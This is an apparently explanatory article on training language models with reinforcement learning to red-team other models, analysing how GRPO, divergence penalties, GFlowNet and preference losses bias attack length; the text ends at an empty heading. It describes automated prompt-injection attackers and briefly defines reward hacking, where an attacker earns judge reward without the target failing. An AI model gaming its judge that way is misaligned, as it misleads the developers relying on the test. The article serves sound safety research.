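# Length bias and reward hacking in reinforcement-learning-trained language-model attackers

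## How a language model is trained to attack another

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose so that its developers find the faults before someone hostile does. For large language models, the attacks are mostly prompts, which people at first wrote by hand. In 2022 Perez and colleagues trained one language model to write prompts that attack another, as Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues recount in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), and several companies now work this way. The attacker is the language model that writes the prompts, and the target is the model under test, which answers them. The judge, a classifier or another language model, determines whether the attack succeeded, and its output becomes the attacker's reward. Developers use this reward to train the attacker with reinforcement learning, a family of methods that make rewarded outputs more probable.

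An attacker can also earn reward by reward hacking, which means finding outputs that the judge marks as successes although the target did nothing wrong. This raises the attacker's score but makes the test less useful. Training may also introduce length bias, pushing the attacker towards outputs of a certain length for reasons unrelated to how well they work. Both problems can lead to degenerate attacks, which are empty, fragmentary or off-task outputs that do not really test the target. The training method itself may favour short outputs because of how it adds up probabilities, but whether it does depends on the details of a training step.

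### Why developers do it

Developers usually train a model to attack another because human testers can't produce attacks at the scale needed. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which announces an attacker of that name, argues that exercises with human testers take a long time to design and yield too few attacks to train a robust model. Much of the concern is with prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI reports that in its replica of a prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), one of the researchers says people fall behind because agents now handle files, websites and other agents' messages, each of which offers another way to attack.

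OpenAI then used the attacker's prompts to train GPT-5.6 to resist them, as Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in the technical paper *GPT-Red*. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) write in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* that fixed benchmarks become less useful as developers train against them, whereas an attacker can adapt to the weaknesses of a particular target. They see such an attacker as a complement to human testers, not a replacement.

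### One training step

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes a minimal version of the procedure. The attacker, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, receives a behaviour to test and a note that the context is an authorised safety evaluation, but no examples or list of strategies. It writes 16 attacks for each of 96 behaviours, 1,536 in all. The target, Microsoft's small model Phi-4-mini, responds to each attack. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark then judges whether the attack succeeded, and the attacker's only reward is 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training program compares the 16 attacks on each behaviour with one another and adjusts the attacker accordingly, and the adjusted attacker writes the next batch. In some of Tava's runs, the target was also trained after every second round, while in one it stayed fixed.

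Other developers add to this setup. GPT-Red can test drafts on the target before it submits a final attack, and only the final attack is scored. The judge can also return a finer-grained reward than 1 or 0. Padmakumar and colleagues use three reward levels. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, use the probability that a judge model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the attack met its goal. A reward of 1 or 0 that is given once, after the whole output, and is rarely 1 at first is called a sparse binary reward. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI cites sparse and delayed success signals as one reason it chose reinforcement learning.

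The attacker writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one and adds it to the text. The attack ends when the attacker draws a special stop token or reaches a cap (300 tokens in Tava's runs). No other setting controls the length, so each draw also determines whether the attack continues.

The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Suppose an attacker writes two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and then stops, with probability 0.8. The output has probability 0.08. Programs work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum: −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.22 = −2.53. This summed log-probability has more terms for longer outputs, which is the basis for the suspicion about short attacks.

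### From the reward to the update

Training tries to raise the attacker's expected reward: the reward of every possible output, weighted by the attacker's probability of writing it. Nobody can sum over all possible outputs. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard way round this. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. With that substitution the gradient of the expected reward becomes an average, which a program can estimate from samples:

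∇J = average over sampled outputs y of R(y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here J is the expected reward, x is the instruction the attacker receives, π(y | x) is the probability that the attacker outputs y given x, and R(y) is the reward for y. The symbol ∇ gives the direction of change in the attacker's weights that increases a quantity fastest. The rule is called a policy gradient, where "policy" means the model being trained. In practice, the attacker writes some attacks, and training makes each successful one more probable.

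The target and the judge affect the formula only through the number R, so the program doesn't have to differentiate through them. This helps because text consists of discrete tokens and, as Beutel and colleagues note, success criteria for text often have no gradient.

With a reward of 1 or 0, the rule in this form ignores failed attacks, because their updates are multiplied by zero. It also gives noisy estimates. Subtracting a baseline from the reward helps with both problems. The baseline is the expected reward, for instance the average over recent attacks, and the advantage is the reward minus that baseline. An attack that did better than expected becomes more probable, and one that did worse becomes less probable. A baseline that does not depend on the attack in question changes the noise in the update but not its average, because the attacker's probabilities always sum to 1, so the average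 of ∇ log π over its own outputs is zero and remains zero when multiplied by a constant.

An older method, proximal policy optimization, learns its baseline with a second network, the critic. The critic must be about as large as the model being trained, and Shen and colleagues warn that it becomes numerically unstable when rewards are sparse or binary. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues published in 2024, drops the critic. It samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

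### A group of four attacks

If only attack A succeeds out of four attacks on one behaviour, the average reward is 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each attack's reward, and its usual form also divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4), or about 0.433.

| Attack | Reward | Advantage without division | Advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|
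| A | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| B | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| C | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

(Software that puts 3 instead of 4 under the root gets a standard deviation of 0.5, and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.)

Within this group, the division only multiplies every advantage by the same number, so A still counts three times as much as B. Across groups, it gives extra weight to rare successes, and early in training nearly all successes are rare. In a group of 16 attacks with a single success, that success has an advantage of 0.94 without the division and 3.87 with it. In a group where half the attacks work, each success has an advantage of 0.5 without the division and 1 with it. Tava keeps the division. Some related methods without a critic, such as one that compares each output with the average of the others in its group, leave it out.

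GRPO then copies an attack's advantage to each of its tokens, without identifying which words made the attack succeed or fail. The update pushes up the probability of every token in A, including the stop token, and pushes down the probability of every token in B, C and D. Two further terms limit the update. In Tava's version, the incentive to change a token's probability disappears once that probability has moved 20% in the desired direction since the update began, and a small penalty discourages drift from the original model. The loss also combines outputs of different lengths, and implementations differ in what they divide by.

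If all four attacks had failed, the average would have been 0 and so would every advantage. The attacker would have learned nothing from the group, as it would from a group in which every attack succeeded. This is a problem early in training, when few attacks succeed. In three earlier runs with the same models, which Tava describes in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the median success rate in the first three updates was 4.2%, and only 39% of the groups provided any training signal. By the last three updates, these figures had risen to 40.1% and 89%. If every early attack had had the same independent 4.2% chance of success, about half the groups of 16 would have contained a success. The lower figure of 39% suggests that the early successes were concentrated on the easier behaviours, so the first updates depended on a minority of groups.

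### The judge reads the target's answer

When a model learns mathematics by reinforcement learning, it writes a solution and a checker scores that solution. When a model learns to attack another, it writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge normally scores the answer rather than the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the result as a gap in credit assignment, since the attacker "receives no direct feedback on its own output".

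The length of an attack can then affect the reward only by changing what the target does. The reward can also be noisy, because a target that samples its answers at random may comply with a prompt once and refuse it the next time, giving the same attack a reward of 1 and then 0. Tava avoids this by having the target always choose its most probable token.

Many developers add a check on the attacker's text. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a second score for whether the prompt is coherent and sticks to its objective. Padmakumar and colleagues give the lowest of their three rewards to an output from which no attack can be extracted, and Wallace and colleagues give 0 to an invalid attack. With these checks, the reward depends directly on the attacker's wording and may also depend directly on its length.

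### Three meanings of length bias

"Length bias" can refer to a judge that scores some lengths higher than others, a loss that gives unequal weight to outputs of different lengths, or training that finds short successful attacks first and then stays near them. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others, and each needs a different remedy.

The loss is the easiest to examine because its effect follows from the formula. Standard GRPO divides each output's token terms by that output's length, so a token in a long attack changes the attacker less than a token in a short one, even if the judge is perfect.

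Early discoveries can bias the length of an attacker's prompts even when the judge is accurate and the loss favors no particular length. Some attacks succeed more often than others for reasons unrelated to training, which Tava calls the success edge. Rewarding them may then make similar attacks more common in the next round, where they succeed again. In Tava's experiments, attacks that most resembled a success from the previous round succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled a failure, even against a fixed target. But Tava studied the variety of attacks rather than their length, had one run per condition, and does not claim to show that training amplifies the initial edge. If the same process applies to length, an attacker whose first successes are short will keep writing short attacks, and likewise for long ones. If short attacks really do work better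 against a given target, the attacker has learned a useful preference. Only the part of the preference that depends on which success came first is bias, and measuring it takes repeated runs from different random starts.

Most people in the field use "length bias" to mean a judge's preference for certain lengths, and judges are known to favour long answers. Chat models commonly learn from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would choose. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, had such a model score 4,000 outputs and found a strong correlation between score and length. They explain that annotators may prefer longer answers, and that a reward model can learn this pattern more easily than it can learn what makes an answer helpful. Reinforcement learning then lengthens the answers without adding useful information. To correct this,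 they trained two reward models together, a large one meant to capture what people want and a small one meant to capture the effect of length, and discarded the small one before reinforcement learning began. Language models that act as judges also tend to favour verbose answers, according to the 2026 survey by Shen and colleagues.

None of this applies directly to attackers. The bias favors long text, whereas the suspicion is about short attacks, and it concerns the text the judge reads, which here is the target's answer. A judge that scores longer answers higher would reward an attacker for getting long answers from the target, and a one-line prompt may do that as well as a page-long one.

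## What the summed log-probability does to length

A token's probability is at most 1, so its log-probability is at most 0, and each extra token lowers the summed log-probability or leaves it unchanged. Long attacks therefore tend to have lower sums than short ones. This alone does not show that the policy gradient, which raises the sums of rewarded attacks, favours short ones.

The statement about sums is mostly right, but it has exceptions because a complete output includes the stop token. An attacker that almost never stops mid-sentence may give a finished sentence a higher probability than half of it followed by a stop. The conclusion is wrong because the policy gradient uses how an output's sum changes with the attacker's weights and never compares one output's sum with another's.

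### Why the plain policy gradient favours no length

Programs usually implement a policy gradient by minimising a loss, which for one output is minus its advantage times its log-probability. Suppose two attacks both succeed with an advantage of 1, and each of their tokens has a log-probability of −2. An attack of 20 tokens then has a loss of 40, and an attack of 200 tokens has a loss of 400. The larger loss does not itself push the attacker to write less, because both attacks have already been written when the program computes the loss. The program treats the texts as fixed and computes which change in the weights would make them more probable. Adding 1,000 to either loss would not alter the update, because a constant has no gradient.

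The average effect of training follows from a short derivation. Leaving out the instruction x, the expected reward is a sum over every possible output, of every length:

J = Σ π(y) R(y)

The reward for a given text does not depend on the attacker's weights, so ∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y). The policy gradient averages R(y) ∇ log π(y), which equals R(y) ∇π(y) / π(y), over sampled outputs, and the expected value of that average is

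Σ π(y) × R(y) × ∇π(y) / π(y) = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = ∇J

The π(y) at the front is how often the attacker writes y, and the π(y) in the denominator comes from the logarithm. The two cancel, and the number of tokens does not appear in the result. Any particular long attack is improbable and so rarely sampled, but when it is sampled, dividing by its small probability makes up for its rarity.

The table illustrates the cancellation with a toy attacker whose only decision is whether to stop. Before each token, it stops with probability 0.1, regardless of what it has written so far. The last column gives the derivative of an attack's log-probability with respect to the stop probability. If the attack earns a reward of 1, this derivative is also its push on the stop probability. A positive push raises the stop probability, which makes future attacks shorter.

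| Tokens before stopping | Chance of this length | Summed log-probability | Push on the stop probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −2.30 | +10.0 |
| 4 | 6.6% | −2.72 | +5.6 |
| 9 | 3.9% | −3.25 | 0 |
| 29 | 0.5% | −5.36 | −22.2 |

The average attack has nine tokens. About 61% of attacks are shorter and push the model towards stopping earlier, while 35% are longer and, on average, push it more strongly towards stopping later. If every attack earns the same reward, the two effects cancel and the expected change in length is zero, even though the longest attacks have the lowest summed log-probabilities.

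If only attacks of ten tokens or more succeed, the average push becomes −3.9, so the attacker learns to write longer attacks. The average push in this example is always minus the covariance between reward and length, divided by 0.9. Attacks therefore get longer if long ones succeed more often and shorter if they succeed less often. A single batch can still push the wrong way by chance, for instance when its few successes all happen to be short.

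The usual additions to the method mostly don't change this result. GRPO's baseline depends slightly on the attack, since the group average includes the attack's own reward, but this only shrinks the expected update, by one sixteenth in a group of 16. With rewards of 1 and 0, dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the direction of the average update for each tested behaviour. The derivation no longer holds exactly if the program takes several steps on the same batch and clips the changes, or if it divides each attack's terms by the attack's length.

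### Do long outputs count for more?

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *MobileRL*, that giving all successful runs the same reward biases training towards longer ones, "since they contribute more gradient terms". They trained models to operate Android phones by tapping, swiping and typing, with a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of each task.

Long outputs can produce larger updates. In the toy example, the update from the 29-token attack is more than twice as large as the update from the empty one, and it favours greater length. But counting the terms in one successful run leaves out how rare such attacks are. It also leaves out long failures, which push just as readily towards shorter outputs when the reward has a baseline.

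The average of ∇ log π is zero for single tokens, as it is for whole outputs. If the choice of a token does not affect success, its term in the update therefore averages to zero, and adding more such tokens does not push the update in any consistent direction.

The extra terms add noise. With a constant reward, terms at different positions are uncorrelated, so their squared sizes add up. If the terms are similar in size, an output with ten times as many tokens produces an update about √10, or 3.2, times as large.

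Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, reach a similar result for chat models that learn from a reward model. They assume that one final reward gives all the tokens in an output advantages of the same sign, and that the gradient terms at different positions do not tend to oppose each other. Under these assumptions, the expected squared size of the gradient grows at least in proportion to length. They add that this "does not necessarily encourage longer outputs per se", but they are concerned that training becomes unstable when the size of an update depends on output length.

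To reduce the instability, they divide the reward among an answer's sentences and then among the tokens of each sentence. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the average step-to-step change in the training objective fell from 0.0113 to 0.0010, although the reported spread was larger than either average. This supports their account of noise but is not direct evidence of whether answers grow longer.

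Xu and colleagues dealt with length by changing the reward. A successful run of T steps earns

1 − α (T − T_min) / T

where T_min is the number of steps in the shortest successful run on the same task and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. With α at 1 and a shortest success of 10 steps, a 20-step success earns 0.5 and a 40-step success earns 0.25. A failure earns 0 however short it is. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the model succeeded 71.1% of the time with this adjustment and 69.1% without it, averaged over three runs. It also tended to finish in fewer steps.

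A reward for short runs shortened them, as one would expect under almost any loss. It is less clear whether equal rewards had lengthened them. Xu and colleagues suggest that runs became overly long without the adjustment, but the loss in their paper already divides each run's terms by its number of steps, so a long run has more terms, each with proportionally less weight. They also train on stored successes from earlier versions of the model, whereas the derivation above assumes that every output comes from the current model. Either of these could affect length even if the number of terms had no effect.

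### When the sum becomes part of the reward

A summed log-probability can penalise length if a developer includes it in the reward. Training compares rewards between outputs, so a penalty that grows with every token puts long outputs at a disadvantage.

The most common example is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the attacker before reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues give the standard objective as the expected reward minus a coefficient times the divergence between the two models. For a single output y, an estimate of the divergence is log π(y) − log π_ref(y), where π_ref is the reference model. This is also a sum over tokens, measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms.

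If the divergence averages 0.05 nats per token and the coefficient is 0.3, each token lowers the reward by 0.015. A 20-token attack accumulates 1 nat and loses 0.3, while a 200-token attack accumulates 10 nats and loses 3.0. If success is worth 1, the short attack earns 0.7 when it succeeds and −0.3 when it fails. The long attack earns −2.0 even when it succeeds, which is worse than a short failure. At this rate of drift, a successful attack earns a positive reward only if it is shorter than about 67 tokens. Chen and colleagues use a coefficient of 0.15 in their own training, which would halve these penalties and double the length limit.

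The penalty has more influence when the reward is sparse. If the program subtracts the penalty before comparing the attacks in a group, a group of failures no longer has equal rewards. Four failed attacks of 20, 40, 60 and 80 tokens would earn −0.3, −0.6, −0.9 and −1.2. After GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, the shortest attack would have an advantage of 1.34 and the longest −1.34. Without the penalty, a lone success in a group of four has an advantage of 1.73. The group of failures would therefore push the attacker strongly towards short failures, even though it contains no information about success.

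This pressure depends on how far the attacker has drifted from the reference model. At the start of training, the two models are identical and the penalty is zero at every length. Later, the attacker can reduce the penalty by stopping sooner or by writing text to which the reference model assigns higher probability. Changing how often it stops also counts as drift, so moving to much shorter attacks itself adds to the penalty.

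If training could reach the best possible attacker under this objective, length would drop out again. That attacker's probabilities are

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) / 0.3)

Relative to failures, every success becomes about 28 times more probable than it was under the reference model, whether it has 20 tokens or 200. Two equally successful attacks keep the relative probabilities they started with. The divergence of any one success can't exceed 3.3 nats, so a 200-token success can average at most 0.017 nats per token. The long attack in the example has diverged by 10 nats, well above this limit. Training might correct this by shortening the attacks instead of keeping their length and moving the wording back towards the reference model.

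Standard GRPO keeps the divergence penalty outside the reward and averages it over each output's tokens, so the penalty doesn't grow with length. Two developers who both report a "divergence penalty" may therefore be using penalties that affect length quite differently.

### Attackers that match a distribution

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, use the summed log-probability more directly. Their training aims to make each output's probability proportional to its reward. According to *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026), Lee and colleagues first applied the method to red teaming in 2024. Its appeal is that it produces varied attacks. In the paper's tests, an attacker trained by proximal policy optimization succeeded with 91.7% of its 1,024 attacks, but these included only about three distinct ones.

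Lee and colleagues trained their attacker with a loss called trajectory balance:

(log Z + log π(y) − log R(y))²

Z is a learned estimate of the total reward of all possible attacks. The loss is zero when π(y) = R(y) / Z. Training compares log π(y) with the log of the reward, so the value of log π(y) matters as well as its gradient.

If R is only the judge's score, the target favours long attacks as a group. It gives two attacks with the same score equal probability, and there are far more long texts than short ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each additional token multiplies the number of possible texts by 50,000. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but they stay in the target if the judge scores gibberish above zero. Kwon and colleagues mention scores of 0.2 to 0.3 for such text. When they trained on the judge's score alone, the attacker found no successful attacks.

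A common remedy multiplies the reward by the probability of the attack under a reference model, which makes gibberish very unlikely. It also penalizes each additional token heavily. If every token has a log-probability of −3 nats, the reference probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ for a 5-token attack and about 9 × 10⁻²⁷ for a 20-token attack. If the judge scores both attacks equally, the attacker should write the short one about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ times as often as the long one. The judge's score lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot realistically make up such a difference.

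That comparison is between two individual attacks, but there are many more possible attacks of 20 tokens than of 5. Suppose the reference model always chooses evenly among 20 tokens, or about 3 nats per token. It can write 3.2 million different texts of 5 tokens and about 10²⁶ of 20 tokens. The number of texts grows with length exactly as fast as the probability of each one falls. If the same share of texts succeeds at both lengths, the ratio of total probability between the two lengths is the same under the target as under the reference model.

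Developers can upset this balance by raising the reference probability to a power. With a power above 1, each added token lowers the probability by more than the growth in the number of texts can offset, which favours short attacks, while a power below 1 favours long ones. The balance may also fail in practice because it depends on the attacker finding a fair share of the long attacks. If the attacker has found only one good attack of each length, its target still overwhelmingly favours the short one. Kwon and colleagues list their batch size, learning rate and other training settings but give no minimum or maximum length.

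Their own method, Stable-GFlowNet, makes three changes. The first removes Z by comparing attacks in pairs:

[log (π(y₁) / π(y₂)) − log (R(y₁) / R(y₂))]²

This change makes training steadier but has the same optimum as the trajectory-balance loss, so it does not affect which lengths the target favours. A second change ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, because the difference between them may be noise. The change that matters most for length replaces the reference probability with a fluency check. The program finds the seven tokens that the reference model considers least likely, averages their log-probabilities, and sets the reward to zero if the average falls below a threshold.

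Kwon and colleagues compared this check with several alternatives, including a minimum on the log-probability summed over the whole attack. The table gives the number of distinct successful attacks.

| Treatment of the judge's score | Trajectory-balance loss | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplied by reference probability | 14 | 20 |
| Minimum for the summed log-probability | 65 | 78 |
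| Minimum for the average of the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Setting a minimum for the summed log-probability acts almost like a cap on length. Kwon and colleagues give −150 as an example, which allows 50 tokens at 3 nats per token. They report that this rule led to shorter attacks because it indirectly rewards them. This is direct evidence that a summed log-probability can shorten a trained attacker's output, although it comes from sample attacks and not from a measurement of average length. Under this rule, the sum determines whether an attack earns its reward, which is not the case in a plain policy gradient.

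Averaging the seven least likely tokens removes most of this effect, and Kwon and colleagues found that their method often produced longer and more complex attacks. Some dependence on length remains, because once an attack has seven tokens, adding more can lower the average but never raise it.

Kwon and colleagues describe the attacks from the older GFlowNet method as generally short and simple. They attribute this to unstable training, which leaves the attacker fixed on a few high rewards. This could explain the short attacks even if the summed log-probability didn't favour short text.

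### Preference losses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected, without a policy gradient. It computes log π(y) − log π_ref(y) for each output and trains the model to make this difference larger for the preferred one. Before training, the difference is zero for every output, so short outputs have no initial advantage. Length matters once the model begins to change. A gain of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 0.2 nats over 20 tokens and 2 nats over 200, so small changes to each token can produce a large difference for a long output. Whether this favors long or short outputs depends on which kind is preferred in the training pairs.

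DPO trained attackers poorly in Kwon and colleagues' comparison, with about five successes in 1,024 attempts. Its treatment of length has mattered more for chat models than for attackers. SimPO, a 2024 variant by Meng, Xia and Chen, drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token. Without a reference model, plain sums would start short outputs at higher scores. At an average log-probability of −2 per token, a 20-token output starts at −40 and a 200-token output at −400. Averaging starts both at −2, but changing a single token's probability then has one tenth as much effect on the longer output's score.

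## Dividing the loss by length

Standard GRPO divides the sum of each output's token terms by that output's length. This biases training toward short successes and long failures, whereas the undivided sum favours no particular length.

The algebra holds for any language model that learns this way, including an attacker. But the experiments that compare these losses trained reasoning models rather than attackers. Reasoning models write long solutions, in these experiments mostly to mathematics problems.

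### Two outputs under three losses

Suppose an attacker writes two attacks on the same behaviour, one of 10 tokens and one of 100. Their advantages are A₁₀ and A₁₀₀, and their summed log-probabilities are S₁₀ and S₁₀₀. A sequence-mean loss averages within each attack and then across attacks:

−½ × (A₁₀ S₁₀ / 10 + A₁₀₀ S₁₀₀ / 100)

A token-mean loss divides everything by the total number of tokens:

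−(A₁₀ S₁₀ + A₁₀₀ S₁₀₀) / 110

A constant-normaliser loss divides by the same fixed number whatever the attacker writes, for instance a cap of 300 tokens:

−½ × (A₁₀ S₁₀ + A₁₀₀ S₁₀₀) / 300

The table shows how much weight each loss gives to a token and to a whole attack, before the advantage multiplies it.

| Loss | Token in the short attack | Token in the long attack | Whole short attack | Whole long attack |
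|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-mean | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Token-mean | 0.0091 | 0.0091 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Constant-normaliser | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.017 | 0.17 |

For these two attacks, the token-mean and constant-normaliser losses differ only by an overall factor, which acts like a different learning rate. This factor changes with the lengths of the attacks. If the long attack had 200 tokens, the token-mean weight of every token would fall to 0.0048, while the constant-normaliser weight would stay at 0.0017.

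### What the sequence-mean loss optimises

Assume that every attack comes from the current attacker, that the program takes one step per batch without clipping, and that the baseline is a fixed number b. Let T(y) be the number of tokens in attack y. The sequence-mean update then averages

(R(y) − b) / T(y) × ∇ log π(y)

This is the ordinary policy gradient with (R(y) − b) / T(y) in place of the reward. Neither the reward of a given text nor its length depends on the attacker's weights, so the probabilities cancel as they did for the plain sum, and the expected update is

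∇ Σ π(y) (R(y) − b) / T(y)

Training therefore raises the expected value of reward minus baseline, divided by length. With a baseline of 0.1, the four kinds of attack have these values:

| Outcome | 10 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +0.09 | +0.009 |
| Failure | −0.01 | −0.001 |

Dividing the loss by length rewards a short success ten times as strongly as one ten times as long, and penalizes short failures more strongly by the same factor. The baseline also affects the average update, unlike with the plain sum, because a constant divided by length varies with length.

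The success rate relative to the baseline b determines which effect dominates. If attacks of length T succeed with probability p, their average value is (p − b) / T. When both lengths succeed 30% of the time, short attacks have an average value of 0.02 and long ones 0.002, so the attacker learns to write less. At 2%, the values are −0.008 for short attacks and −0.0008 for long ones, so it learns to write more. At exactly 10%, the two effects cancel and length has no influence on the average update.

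GRPO uses the group's average reward as a baseline, which approximates the attacker's current success rate on that behaviour. Successes and failures therefore exert equal and opposite total pressure, however rare success is. In a group of 16 with one success, the success has an advantage of 3.87 and the 15 failures have advantages totalling −3.87. A sparse reward alone therefore doesn't push standard GRPO towards short or long attacks. If success is equally likely at every length, there is no net pressure on length.

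The distortion appears when success rates differ. Suppose an attacker writes four lengths equally often and succeeds 10% of the time overall:

| Tokens | Success rate | Average value after division |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | +0.0020 |
| 50 | 6% | −0.0008 |
| 100 | 20% | +0.0010 |
| 300 | 2% | −0.0003 |

The 100-token attacks work best, but training favours the 10-token ones. Among the below-average lengths, it favours the 300-token attacks, which work least often. A constant-normaliser loss would rank all four lengths by success rate. The sequence-mean loss still ranks every above-average length ahead of every below-average one, so it can't make attacks shorter when only long ones beat the average.

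By the same reasoning, attacks in a style that usually works get shorter and attacks in a style that usually fails get longer, so average length may start to fall once the successful style becomes common.

### Removing the division

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) described this bias in GRPO and proposed removing it. They also found the division by length in five open-source implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every block of text has the same length.

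The variant Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right") divides the loss by a constant rather than by each answer's length, and it also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. When a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on competition mathematics, its answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while with Dr. GRPO they grew less. Wrong answers on five test sets were also substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO. The published curves show reasoning performance holding up. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters showed a similar difference between the methods.

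This fits the prediction about long failures. The predicted effect on short successes is harder to detect, because answers lengthened overall under both losses. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, which changes how much hard questions count relative to easy ones. Hard questions tend to need longer answers, so this second change may also affect length. The paper's 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but that score reflects the whole training recipe, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

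In their figures for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model whose growing answers prompted the work, wrong answers averaged 8,206 characters and correct ones 4,965, a ratio of 1.65. Before any GRPO update, the averages were 1,039 and 621, a ratio of 1.67, so the relative gap hardly changed with training. A gap between wrong and correct answers is therefore not enough to demonstrate the bias, though this comparison doesn't rule it out, because the trained model failed on different questions.

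In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose a token-mean loss for a related reason. They argue that with the sequence mean, a model learns too little from good long solutions and is corrected too little for long outputs full of gibberish or repetition. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, they found that the sequence mean led to an unhealthy rise in both answer length and entropy, a measure of how random the model's token choices are. The token mean made training steadier.

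The token mean had a small effect on accuracy. When the techniques were added one after another, it raised the AIME 2024 score from 41% to 42%, out of a total rise from 30% to 50%. The recipe already included a penalty for overlong answers by then, which may have left less for the token mean to correct.

The token-mean loss retains a little of the bias because an output's own length is part of the total number of tokens the loss is divided by. If the other 15 attacks in a group contain 750 tokens in total, the program divides the loss from a 10-token attack by 760 and the loss from a 100-token attack by 850. Each token in the short attack therefore counts 12% more than a token in the long one, compared with ten times as much under the sequence mean. Larger groups shrink the difference.

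*λ-GRPO* (2025) describes such fixed weightings as heuristics that only partly reduce length bias, and proposes a learnable weighting. This criticism seems too strong for the constant normaliser, which recovers the plain policy gradient under the assumptions above. This normaliser preserves any length preference that comes from the reward, which is appropriate if longer answers are more often correct.

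Training only on successes or only on failures can separate the two halves of the bias. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports such an experiment, repeated with Dr. GRPO's loss to check whether the length division explained the differences in performance. Both losses produced the same performance trends. So the formula can create a length bias that doesn't explain much of a model's accuracy.

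### When successes and failures differ in length

According to *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the token mean also has a drawback, because it makes the balance between successes and failures depend on their lengths. In a group with 4 successes averaging 50 tokens and 12 failures averaging 100, GRPO's advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. Multiplying these by the number of tokens gives the successes a total weight of about 346 and the failures 693. Under the sequence mean, both totals are 6.9.

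Their remedy, Balanced Aggregation, averages the loss over tokens separately for successes and failures, then weights each average by the number of outputs in its group. This restores the balance without making a short success count as much as a long one. They compared the three losses on two models and two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average percentage accuracy across six test sets at the end of training.

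| Model and training set | Sequence-mean | Token-mean | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

The balanced loss gave the highest final accuracy in three of the four comparisons, though sometimes by only a few tenths of a point. It gave the highest peak accuracy in two.

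Huang and colleagues expect the token mean to do better when output lengths vary widely, and the sequence mean to do better when failures are much longer than successes. They use this to explain why the token mean worked better for the 7-billion-parameter model and the sequence mean for the smaller one. The explanation is plausible but only partly fits the results, since the larger model finished higher with the sequence mean on DAPO-17k.

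It is also doubtful that the imbalance is a bias. A constant-normaliser loss has the same imbalance, because long failures have more token terms there too, yet its average update is the true gradient. In large groups, Balanced Aggregation gives all successes one multiplier and all failures another, which amounts to a plain policy gradient with a different baseline (about 0.14 instead of 0.25 in the example). The average update for a given prompt keeps the same direction, but the noise and the relative weight of different prompts can change.

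Huang and colleagues cite as evidence for the imbalance that the token-mean loss drifted well above zero during training while the other two losses stayed close to it. Differences in length alone can explain this. In the example, before the model has changed, the token-mean loss is (693 − 346) / 1,400, or about 0.25, and the sequence-mean loss is exactly zero. The better final accuracies are stronger evidence that balancing helps, perhaps by making training less noisy.

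Balanced Aggregation has a weakness when the attacker's reward is sparse. If a group contains only one success, the average length of its successes is the length of that one attack, so the method divides that attack's loss by its own length, exactly as the sequence mean would. Across groups, a short lone success then counts for more than a long one. The method avoids this only when groups contain several successes.

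### Clipping whole outputs

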